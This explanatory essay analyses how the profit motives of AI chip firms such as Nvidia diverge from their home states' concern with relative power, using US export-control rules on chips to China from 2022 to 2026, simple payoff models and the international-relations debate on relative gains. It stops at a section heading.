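# How the aims of AI firms and their home states diverge in models of international rivalry

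## The firms, the states and the rules on what may be sold

Firms that build AI systems, and firms that make the chips for them, earn money by selling to customers around the world. Their home governments value that income too, but they also care how strong their country is relative to its rivals, and a profitable sale can reduce that relative strength.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, for example, Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, sold $2.4 billion worth of data-centre chips to customers in China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without giving a reason. The chips belong to a family that includes the H200, which the US government had in effect barred from China until January 2026 because it was concerned about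 what the Chinese military might do with that much computing power. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the sale, but it is much harder to say whether the US government wanted it, since American officials gave several different answers within four years.

A firm's *home state* is the state where it has its headquarters and whose law binds it first. A *rival state* is one whose gain in power the home state counts as its own loss. Nvidia's home state is the United States, and the rival state is China. The roles are reversed for Huawei, a Chinese company that designs competing chips.

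### Who makes what

An AI model sits on top of several other industries, and different countries are strong in different ones.

| Layer | What its firms sell | A leading firm | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that print and etch circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Chips for AI, which other firms manufacture | Nvidia | United States |
| Chip manufacture | Production of other firms' designs | TSMC | Taiwan |
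| Cloud services | Computing time in data centres, for rent | Amazon | United States |
| Models | Use of trained AI systems | OpenAI | United States |

China has its own firms at every layer: AMEC in equipment, Huawei in design, SMIC in manufacturing, Alibaba in cloud services and DeepSeek in models. Japan matters too, mostly for equipment. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, names the Netherlands and Japan as the allies whose cooperation the United States most needs for its equipment controls.

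Nvidia designs the H200 chip in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan with Dutch machines, so more than one government can hold up a sale. The American government can reach further than most. Under its "foreign direct product rule", US controls can apply to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC therefore has to pay close attention to American law, although it answers to Taiwanese law first.

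All these firms directly or indirectly supply *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and Nvidia's chips are good at doing many multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite estimates that large models' demand for computing doubles every six to ten months. Spending has risen too. ABC News reported in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) that five big technology companies put more than $400 billion into capital investment in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected a further rise of 75% in 2026.

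Armies and weapons laboratories want the same machines as civilian buyers. American law calls such goods "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. In an early case, US officials placed China's National University of Defense Technology under export restrictions in 2015 for its part in supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to turn commercial advances to military use. This makes it hard for American officials to prevent military use by banning sales to the army alone.

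### How a licence works

An *export control* is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States the authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's auditors, the Act empowers the President, who acts mainly through the Department of Commerce. The department keeps a Commerce Control List of items that may need a licence, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the work. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people, including Huawei, that sellers may not supply without a licence.

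For chips, BIS has to decide where "advanced" begins, and it does this with arithmetic. Its main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The 2 is there because each step is two operations. The length, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on is b. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

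The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia avoided the rule by slowing the connection on its chips for China to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS responded in October 2023 by judging chips on TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test is meant to cover small chips that stay under the main TPP limit but that a buyer could connect in large numbers. By January 2025 a chip fell into the strictest class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A milder class covered chips somewhat below those limits.

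Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers and has an area of 800 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000 and its density is 20, so it needs a licence on either test. If the designer switches off most of the circuits, leaving 140 trillion steps a second, the TPP drops to 2,240 and the density to 2.8. That is low enough to escape the milder class as well, so under these limits the firm may sell the chip to China without a licence. Nvidia cut down a chip in a similar way to make the H20 for the Chinese market.

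A seller can apply for a licence to export a chip above the limits, and the review policy sets the starting point for the decision. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS expects to refuse and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. BIS made clear in 2023 that it can still approve an application under this policy, but few sellers would count on that. Some lawyers describe such a review as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under *case-by-case review*, BIS and the other reviewing agencies start with no presumption and decide on the particulars of the application.

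The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the invented chip with a TPP of 16,000 might well get in. Its seller would then have to certify a good deal more:

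- that no American customer will wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
- that the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- that an independent American laboratory will test the goods before they leave.

Even then BIS may refuse. The bureau says these conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a concern about relative position, which exporters do not record in their accounts.

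### The American chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The rules have changed direction more than once.

- **October 2022.** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for certain chipmaking equipment, on their way to China. Nvidia's best chips of the time, the A100 and H100, are both caught.
- **October 2023.** BIS extends the controls to the slower versions that firms had made for China, using the density test described above.
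- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. The United States and 18 partner countries face no licensing, most other countries get quotas of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea face a presumption of denial. The rule also covers, for the first time, the *model weights* of the most powerful closed models. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it.
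- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule nevertheless stayed on the books, and GAO found it still legally in effect a year later.
- **April 2025.** The government stops sales of the H20 to China. Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, calls this a ban. In form it was a new licence requirement.
- **July 2025.** The government reverses itself and says that it will license the H20. In August it approves the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
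- **8 December 2025.** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a 25% payment to the government.
- **13 January 2026.** BIS issues the case-by-case rule for the H200 and similar chips, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It takes effect two days later.
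- **19 November 2026.** A new rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives the threshold: sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in all to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is 750 of the invented chips above. The same rule finally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

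Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts", but the limit on the quality of chips that China may buy has loosened since early 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to China, among chips released up to 2025. Under the rules of early 2025, the chip sold in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the export chip. With the H200 allowed, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as it would have been under the original 2022 limits.

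Those ratios compare one chip with one chip, but a buyer who can't get the best chip can buy more of the second best. Measured in TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 to 2.57, a much smaller change. Both sets of figures rest on the assumption that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells anything comparable. The rules now seem to cover more kinds of transaction and more countries than in 2022, while the limit on the chips themselves seems to have moved back to about where it began.

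### What a model of rivalry contains

A *model*, in the economist's sense rather than the AI sense, is a deliberately simplified description of a situation. A model of rivalry specifies the players who make decisions, the choices open to each player, and the outcome of each combination of choices. Every player attaches a *payoff* to each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about, which may include money, safety or prestige. Payoffs rank outcomes for one player only, so a 10 for a firm and a 3 for a government do not mean that the firm gains more.

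This small model of the licence decision uses invented payoffs. The firm moves first and chooses whether to apply for a licence. If it applies, the government grants or refuses the licence. If it doesn't, both players get 0. A refusal costs the firm 1, for lawyers and paperwork, and leaves the government at 0. A licence is worth 10 to the firm. It is worth 3 to the government if officials think the benefits of the sale outweigh the danger, and −2 if they think the danger outweighs the benefits.

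Solving such a model starts with the last move. A government that would get −2 from approving refuses, and a firm that foresees this doesn't apply. A government that would get 3 approves, so the firm applies. If the firm can't tell which government it faces and puts the chance of approval at p, applying is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds one in eleven. With these numbers, a presumption of denial stops firms from applying only if it is very close to a ban.

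The January 2026 rule contains similar reasoning. BIS estimated that firms would submit about 100 more licence applications a year because they are more likely to apply when review is case by case. The estimated increase is consistent with the simple model.

Modellers choose who counts as a player. The simplest models have two players, America and China, and treat each country's companies as part of it. These models leave out licence applications, because no company is separate from its state. In contrast, the H200 sale needed at least three decisions to go the same way, since China also had to agree. Becher reports that Chinese regulators told the country's technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips in September 2025, then approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s in January 2026. In May, America had given permission for sales to about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had still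 not delivered any chips.

In economics, a *principal* wants something done and depends on an *agent*, which has aims of its own, to do it. Shareholders and a chief executive are the textbook case. Nvidia can be considered an agent of the US government, even though the Commerce Department did not hire it, because the licensing system relies heavily on the exporter. The exporter counts its own shipments, certifies that no American order will suffer, and vouches for how a customer in China will screen its users. BIS can check these statements, and has announced that it will do so routinely, but it starts with what the firm has told it.

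The principal is also not always one office with one view. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In that case, the licensing office was acting as an agent for other parts of the government.

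## Profit and relative power as two different goals

A firm that sells in many countries wants to maximize its total profit, so a dollar from Shanghai counts as much as a dollar from Chicago. Its home state also weighs how each sale affects its power relative to rival states. Writing each goal as one line of algebra is enough to show which sales the firm and the state will disagree about.

### Two rules for one sale

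Suppose a firm can sell one AI chip to a buyer in the rival state. Five quantities matter:

- m is the firm's margin in dollars, the price minus everything the sale costs it.
- s is the share of that margin that the home state values, from 0 to 1. Taxes and dividends to its own citizens count, and dividends to foreigners may not.
- r is the gain in the home state's own capability, in dollars. It might come from research that the sale pays for, or from the rival's dependence on the home state's products.
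- k is the gain in the rival's capability, also in dollars.
- ψ is the *rivalry weight*, which measures how much the state minds one unit of extra capability in its rival's hands. At ψ = 2, the state would give up two dollars of its own benefit to keep one dollar's worth of capability from the rival.

The firm sells whenever m is positive. The state's payoff from the sale is

s·m + r − ψ·k

and the state agrees only if s·m + r exceeds ψ·k. The firm's rule doesn't contain s, r, k or ψ at all.

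As an invented example, suppose m is $20,000, r is $2,000 and k is $15,000. The table gives the state's payoff from the sale for several values of s and ψ.

| Share valued (s) | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 | Break-even ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,000 | $7,000 | −$8,000 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | $12,000 | −$3,000 | −$18,000 | 0.80 |

The break-even value of ψ is (s·m + r) / k. A state that values the whole margin approves the sale when ψ is below about 1.47, and one that values only half the margin approves it when ψ is below 0.8. The firm makes $20,000 in every cell of the table, so it always wants to sell.

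All these quantities are changes relative to what would happen without the sale. When chips are scarce, this affects the margin. If an American customer would have bought the same chip at a margin of $25,000, selling it to the rival loses the firm $5,000, so a firm that maximizes total profit turns the sale down even if it ignores national security. The same baseline applies to k. If the buyer could get a nearly equal chip from someone else, the sale adds only the difference between the two chips to the rival's capability.

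The *divergence* between firm and state consists of the sales that pass one rule and fail the other. Most of the argument over chips is about sales that the firm wants and the state doesn't, but the opposite can happen too. Suppose a sale to a friendly country would lose the firm $1,000 but add $4,000 to the home state's capability and nothing to the rival's. The state would gain $3,000 (at s = 1), but the firm won't sell unless someone covers its loss.

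Subtracting the firm's payoff from the state's gives the size of the difference on a single sale:

(r − ψ·k) − (1 − s)·m

The first bracket is the *security externality*, the effect of a private sale on national security, for which the seller neither pays nor is paid. In economics, an externality is any effect of a deal on people outside it, such as the smoke from a factory. At ψ = 2, the security externality of the worked sale is −$28,000, a loss larger than the firm's whole margin. A government could charge the seller for this externality, at least in principle. The second part arises because some of the profit goes to people whom the state doesn't count, which is unrelated to rivalry.

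### How large can the rivalry weight be?

The result of the worked sale depends on ψ, and nobody can look up its value. Political scientists debated it for much of the late 1980s and 1990s as the problem of *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains compared with what its rival gains from the same exchange. Liberal institutionalists thought that states mostly care about their own gains and can therefore cooperate a good deal. Realists thought that states have to pay attention to the gap because no world government exists to protect a state that has fallen behind, a condition they call *anarchy*.

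Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). States, in Grieco's phrase, are "defensive positionalists". They try above all to stop others from gaining on them, and will turn down a profitable arrangement if they expect a partner to profit more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examined the formula that Grieco offered for this. If V is a state's own payoff, W its partner's, and c its sensitivity to the gap (Grieco used the letter k), the state's utility is

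V − c·(W − V)

In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from an arrangement and its partner gets 60. If c is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. This is a problem for Grieco, because a state that refuses whenever its partner gains more would have rejected the arrangement. Lieshout concluded that the formula doesn't capture the realist idea.

Grieco's formula can be rewritten as (1 + c)·{V − [c/(1 + c)]·W}, which has the same form as the state's rule above, with ψ = c/(1 + c). When c = 0.7, the rivalry weight ψ is about 0.41. Refusing every arrangement in which the partner gains more corresponds to ψ = 1 exactly, which the formula never reaches, however large c becomes.

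In the invented chip sale, the home state gains $22,000 if it counts the whole margin, and the rival gains $15,000. Even a Grieco state with a very high c would approve the sale, because the gap is in its favour. A state would refuse only if its ψ were above 1.47, which would mean giving the rival's gain more weight than Grieco thought states did. If the home state counts only half the margin (s = 0.5), it gains $12,000, and a Grieco state would refuse if its c were above 4.

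A ψ above 1 isn't absurd, though, because the chip sale trades money for capability, while V and W in Grieco's formula are payoffs of the same kind. A state may have to spend $40,000 on defences against a capability that cost its rival $15,000. But a ψ above 1 has to be justified, and a general appeal to anarchy isn't enough to do that.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected the status quo. A state will join an alliance that gives its partner far larger gains than its own if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Lieshout further argued that states are less sensitive to gaps in payoffs when their capabilities differ a lot. If so, ψ should be highest when capabilities are nearly equal. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its January 2026 conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, which looks like this kind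 of concern. A constant ψ can only approximate it, because the thousandth chip might matter far less than the millionth.

### Force, and the number of rivals

Grieco's formula assumes that states care about the gap between their own gains and those of others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead derives this concern from the constraints states face. In Powell's game-theoretic model, relative gains matter when the use of force is a realistic option. A state that only wants to be well off still has to worry about a richer neighbour if that neighbour can use its wealth to attack. The same state could ignore the gap if nobody could gain by fighting.

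A calculation much simpler than Powell's model shows how this works. Suppose the chance of a war is q, and each dollar of capability that the rival adds today would cost the home state L dollars if war came. The expected harm from the sale is then q × L × k, so ψ is q × L. If L is 10, a made-up figure, a 5% chance of war gives a ψ of 0.5, and the home state approves the sale in the worked example. A 20% chance gives a ψ of 2, and it refuses. The state's decision changes only because war is more likely, and it doesn't envy its rival in either case.

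*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, expands on Powell's comparison of states to firms. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it has a monopoly or a hundred competitors. They explain why it behaves differently in the two cases without assuming that its desires differ. The post argues that the dispute over absolute and relative gains was largely about which desires to assume, and that evidence can't settle this. If states' concern with relative gains depends on the security environment, as Powell argued again in 1994, then its strength is something to explain rather than assume.

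Anyone who uses ψ to explain export controls therefore has to estimate it from something other than the controls, such as the chance of a war over Taiwan or what the rival's army could do with the chips. It would be circular to infer a high ψ from a government's ban on a sale and then give the high ψ as the reason for the ban. In the exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

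*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two. As an illustration (not Snidal's proof), suppose a state subtracts twice its rivals' average gain from its own gain. With one rival, the sale in the worked example is worth −$8,000 to the home state. With two equally important rivals, only one of which buys, the average rival gain falls to $7,500 and the sale is worth $7,000. With ten rivals, it is worth $19,000. Refusing to sell would also mean forgoing a gain relative to the nine rivals outside the deal.

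This probably doesn't help the chip trade much. American policy treats one country as the main rival in AI, which puts the trade close to the two-state case, and Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are central. The result is also disputed. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments, and Snidal answered with a further proof that didn't rely on those assumptions. A decade later, Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argued that the analysis of larger numbers of states still rested on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

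In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) studied the same question through two historical cases, Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second. Liberman concluded that relative economic gains aren't very important when there are several great powers, partly because alliances shift, so a state can't be confident that cutting off a trading partner will make it safer. Liberman also argues that economic conflict can make a threatening country more threatening, an effect the state's rule leaves out unless someone adds it. Refusing to sell might therefore raise q, the chance of war in the calculation above. If so, the state should count the danger it avoids by selling as a benefit of the sale, which weakens the case for a ban. Both pairs of countries did end up at war, which could count for or against Liberman's conclusion.

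### Trade as a security externality

The relative-gains debate covered all kinds of cooperation, and the political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield applied its concern to trade. Trade makes both partners richer, and either can spend part of the gain on its armed forces. This effect on security is an externality because the traders don't take it into account. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected trade to be freer within military alliances than across them, since a state is safer when its allies grow stronger and less safe when its adversaries do.

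In the state's rule, an ally is a buyer with a negative ψ. If ψ is −0.2, the sale in the worked example is worth $25,000 to the home state, $5,000 more than it is worth to the firm. The licensing system of January 2025 exempted 18 partner countries, which fits this view. The exemption fits less well with Grieco's view that a state's sensitivity to gaps stays above zero even among allies. Long (2003) noted in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that earlier statistical studies disagreed on whether alliances raise trade between their members.

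How much a sale adds to a rival's power depends on the product and how quickly the rival can put it to military use. In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg (2021) argues that states at war with each other weigh the revenue from trade against the military benefit to the enemy. They therefore keep trading in products that the enemy needs a long time to turn into military capability, and in products that are essential to their own economy. According to a table in *Trade in War*, a book that develops the same argument, a state should stop trading in a product only if the enemy can convert it quickly and the state would lose little revenue by banning it.

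Revenue is counted in s·m + r and conversion time in k. If the extra capability would arrive only after the war the home state expects, k is close to zero for that war, and the sale in the worked example is worth nearly the full $22,000, even to a state with a high ψ. Grinberg's article adds that the longer a state expects a war to last, the more products it will prohibit, because the enemy has more time to use them. A state preparing for decades of rivalry should therefore control more goods than one preparing for a short campaign.

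Chips are hard to place on this scale. A military laboratory that already has a data centre could use them soon after delivery, while chips that run a retailer's recommendation system may never help the army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to count civilian use as well. It predicts that AI systems will do more and more of an economy's work, so a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. On that view, almost any large sale of compute raises k, though the gain from civilian uses comes slowly. The same view implies a higher r for chips that stay at home. Any value of k that relies on this forecast shares its uncertainty.

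A home state that computes k from the chips' specifications alone, however accurately, leaves out how trade changes the rival's arming, which may fall or rise. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that trade with each other and also arm themselves to fight over productive resources. For any given level of arms on the other side, trade reduces each country's incentive to arm. If the two have similar initial resources, both waste less on the conflict. If their resources differ enough, trade can lead one of them to arm more, and then trade may not leave both better off.

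### A payoff without money

The symbol ψ comes from a recent paper about AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each of two competing economies a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's. They call ψ the "rivalry coefficient" and take it to be above zero. Writing A for capability, the payoff is

A(home) − ψ·A(rival)

A chip sale raises the first term by r and the second by k, so it changes this payoff by r − ψ·k, which equals the security externality. The state's rule uses the same payoff but also counts the money.

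A state that cared only about the security payoff, and not about the money, would refuse the worked sale at any ψ above about 0.13, because the sale adds $2,000 to its own capability but $15,000 to the rival's. It would also refuse nearly all exports of advanced chips. The American government has licensed some of them, which suggests that its payoff includes revenue, or that officials think r is much larger than it is in this example. Catalini and colleagues use their equation to explain why neither side in an AI race wants to slow down for safety, and a payoff based only on capabilities may be good enough for that purpose.

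The same paper applies ψ > 0 to competition between AI laboratories, which is harder to accept. A firm loses customers when a competitor improves, but that loss is already counted in its profit. A firm's competitors also aren't necessarily its home state's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but their common home state has no reason to mind when either of them gets better. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips to run a shopping site adds something to China's capability and takes nothing from Nvidia. Catalini and colleagues don't need to separate the two kinds of rivalry, but anyone describing firms and governments that want different things does.

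### Four awkward firms

A *state-owned firm* can still have different aims from its owner. If the government holds all the shares (s = 1) and ψ = 2, the worked sale still costs the government $8,000, but managers whose pay and promotion depend on profit will want to make it. Ownership lets the government count the whole margin and makes it easier to give orders, but the divergence disappears only if managers are told to decide by s·m + r − ψ·k and do so.

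A firm with no sales in the rival state may still have aims that diverge from its home state's, depending on why it has no sales there. If no one there wants its products, there is no divergence. If a ban keeps it out, the firm would still sell there if it could, so the divergence is as large as ever even though the revenue is zero. A sale outside the rival state can also raise k. A data centre in a third country may rent its computing power to Chinese companies, so a chipmaker with no customers in China can still add to China's capability. The American rule on remote access addresses this case. The two payoff rules therefore apply to each sale according to its effects, wherever the buyer is.

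Foreign ownership changes s but not the firm's rule. Suppose the home state collects 20% of the margin in tax, the rest goes to shareholders, and 70% of them live abroad. The state counts the tax and its own residents' dividends, so s is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The break-even ψ for the worked sale falls from 1.47 to 0.72. The state should therefore be stricter with this firm than with one owned by its own citizens, even though the chip and the buyer are the same. In practice, export rules depend on the product, the destination and the user, and I know of no government that would openly set a chip threshold by shareholder nationality.

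A patriotic chief executive is harder to classify. Suppose she minds the rival's gain herself and gives it a weight of φ, so that she sells only if m − φ·k is positive. In the worked sale, she refuses if φ is above 1.33. At φ = 1 she sells, though a home state at ψ = 2 would still want her to refuse. Her duty to shareholders tends to reduce φ towards zero, since they can replace an executive who keeps giving up $20,000 at a time. She may also refuse because the sale would lose the firm government contracts or damage its reputation at home. Those losses belong in m, and an executive with no patriotic feelings would refuse for the same reason. Only a refusal that loses the firm money overall is evidence of a different goal. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a refusal does so, and Nvidia's unexplained halt to its H200 shipments is compatible with either motive.

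### Prosperous states and safe firms

States also want to be rich, and firms also want to operate in a safe country. The contrast still holds because the two rules allow for both aims.

The term s·m represents a state's wish for prosperity. A state with ψ = 0 cares only about its own benefit, so it approves the sale in the worked example at any s. Grinberg's warring states valued revenue even when it came from a customer they were fighting. Prosperity also supports power in the long run, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues include economic competitiveness in a strategy for national security. But a state that wants both prosperity and relative power has to trade one against the other, and ψ is the rate at which it does so.

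The mixture does make motives hard to identify. Liberman argued that earlier studies overstated concern with relative gains because they failed to separate policies meant for security from policies meant for prosperity. The January 2026 condition that no American customer may wait longer for chips could serve either purpose. A government worried about China would want to keep compute at home, but so would a government that had no rival and only wanted to help its own industry.

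Firms also lose if their home state becomes less secure, but the firm that causes the loss bears little of it. At ψ = 2, the worked sale does $28,000 of net harm to the home state's security. If the firm bears 1% of that harm, it loses $280 and gains $20,000. It would have to bear more than 71% for refusal to be more profitable. Even then, it would hesitate to refuse if a competitor would supply the same buyer, because it would lose the margin and the rival state would still get the chip.

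## Conflict of interest or disagreement about facts

The worked example of a sale assumed that everyone knew r, the gain in the home state's capability, and k, the gain in the rival's. In practice nobody knows either number, and a firm and a government can disagree about both even when they want the same thing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America's national security comes first" and that America should have access to more of the most advanced chips than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The second aim concerns relative position, so it implies a rivalry weight above zero. Huang also thinks that permitted sales to China serve this aim. If so, Nvidia and the United States want the same sales, and their interests don't conflict.

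A *conflict of interest* exists over a sale if, at the true values of r and k, the firm profits and the state loses. A *disagreement about facts* exists if the two sides estimate r and k differently but would agree on whether the sale helps the state if they shared the same estimates. In the invented sale, with ψ = 2, the whole margin counted and the officials' earlier estimate of $15,000 for k, the sale is worth −$8,000 to the state. Now suppose the firm thinks that the buyer could get a Chinese chip with 80% of the benefit. By the firm's estimate, the sale then adds only $3,000 to the rival's capability and is worth $16,000 to the state. Someone else might accept the officials' k but think they had underestimated r. At that k, the state gains only if r exceeds $10,000. A dispute over ψ would concern goals rather than facts, so counting Chinese chips could not settle it.

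A firm and its home state can have a conflict of interest and also disagree about the facts. The firm's testimony is then hard to use, because it wants the sale whichever estimates are right. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that selling helps the home state. If the firm would say that selling helps whether or not it does, they should stay at 40%. If the firm always says so when selling helps, but keeps quiet half the time when selling does harm, its testimony should raise their estimate to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%. An interested party can still be right, and outsiders can check its premises one at a time.

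### The case for selling

Huang defended chip sales for 37 minutes of an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Jensen Huang*, and again before two House committees in December. The case has four premises:

- China will get the compute it needs whatever America does, so k is small.
- Developers who use American chips go on depending on American software, so r is large. This is the *dependence argument*.
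- Sales that Nvidia loses go to Huawei, which grows in a protected market.
- Profits from China help to pay for research in America.

Opponents of sales make the *denial argument* that refusing to sell denies China compute it can't replace. Both arguments can be partly right, since the denial argument is mostly about the next two or three years and the other is mostly about the next ten.

### Would China get the compute anyway?

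Huang's example was Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company says found security holes in every major operating system. According to *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on the interview, Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China has in abundance. He also argued that the controls had only moved China's bottleneck from chips to energy, and that China has plenty of energy.

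The production figures don't fit this well. Epoch AI, a research group, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's output of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's total processing performance as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's.

| Estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
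| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |

Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks placed beside the processor to feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before an American export control took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet making the fast kind in volume.

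SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more favourable picture of China's prospects, estimating that the manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips. But these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, need memory to be useful. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI's rough calculation is that Huawei's compute production in 2030 will be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from double the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output and assumes rapid growth, but still puts Huawei's compute production at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

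With production this small, imports could matter a lot. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis of the January rule by the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could allow up to a million H200s into China, with about four times the compute China could produce this year. Epoch AI's count implies a much lower ratio. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million of them would only slightly exceed Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates probably differ partly because Epoch AI includes chips made with foreign memory. On either estimate, a million H200s would more than double what Huawei can supply.

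Actual imports have been smaller. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from data-centre chips in China last quarter. If all of that had come from H200s at the reported price of $27,000, Nvidia would have sold about 89,000 of them, about two-fifths of what Huawei makes in an average quarter.

Market shares can give the opposite impression, that China is successfully replacing foreign chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, up from the firm's December 2025 forecast of about half. But Chinese suppliers' share also rises when foreign chips fail to arrive, and a country can buy 90% of its chips from its own factories and still have far too few. H200 deliveries to China were still highly uncertain at the time of the 2026 forecast.

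The best evidence for Huang's premise comes from models rather than chips. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Chinese developers can evidently get close to the frontier with much less compute, but they didn't necessarily do it with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that domestic chips had never been the main chips used by leading Chinese developers. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

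Whether denying a country chips works depends on what the compute is for. If the danger is a single model that can find security flaws in software, a country needs only enough chips to train it once, and denial may well fail. If power depends on how many copies of a model a country can run in its laboratories, businesses and armed forces, then a gap of 25 to 1 matters a great deal. Cheap energy lets China run less efficient chips, but it doesn't increase the number of chips China has.

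### Dependence on American software

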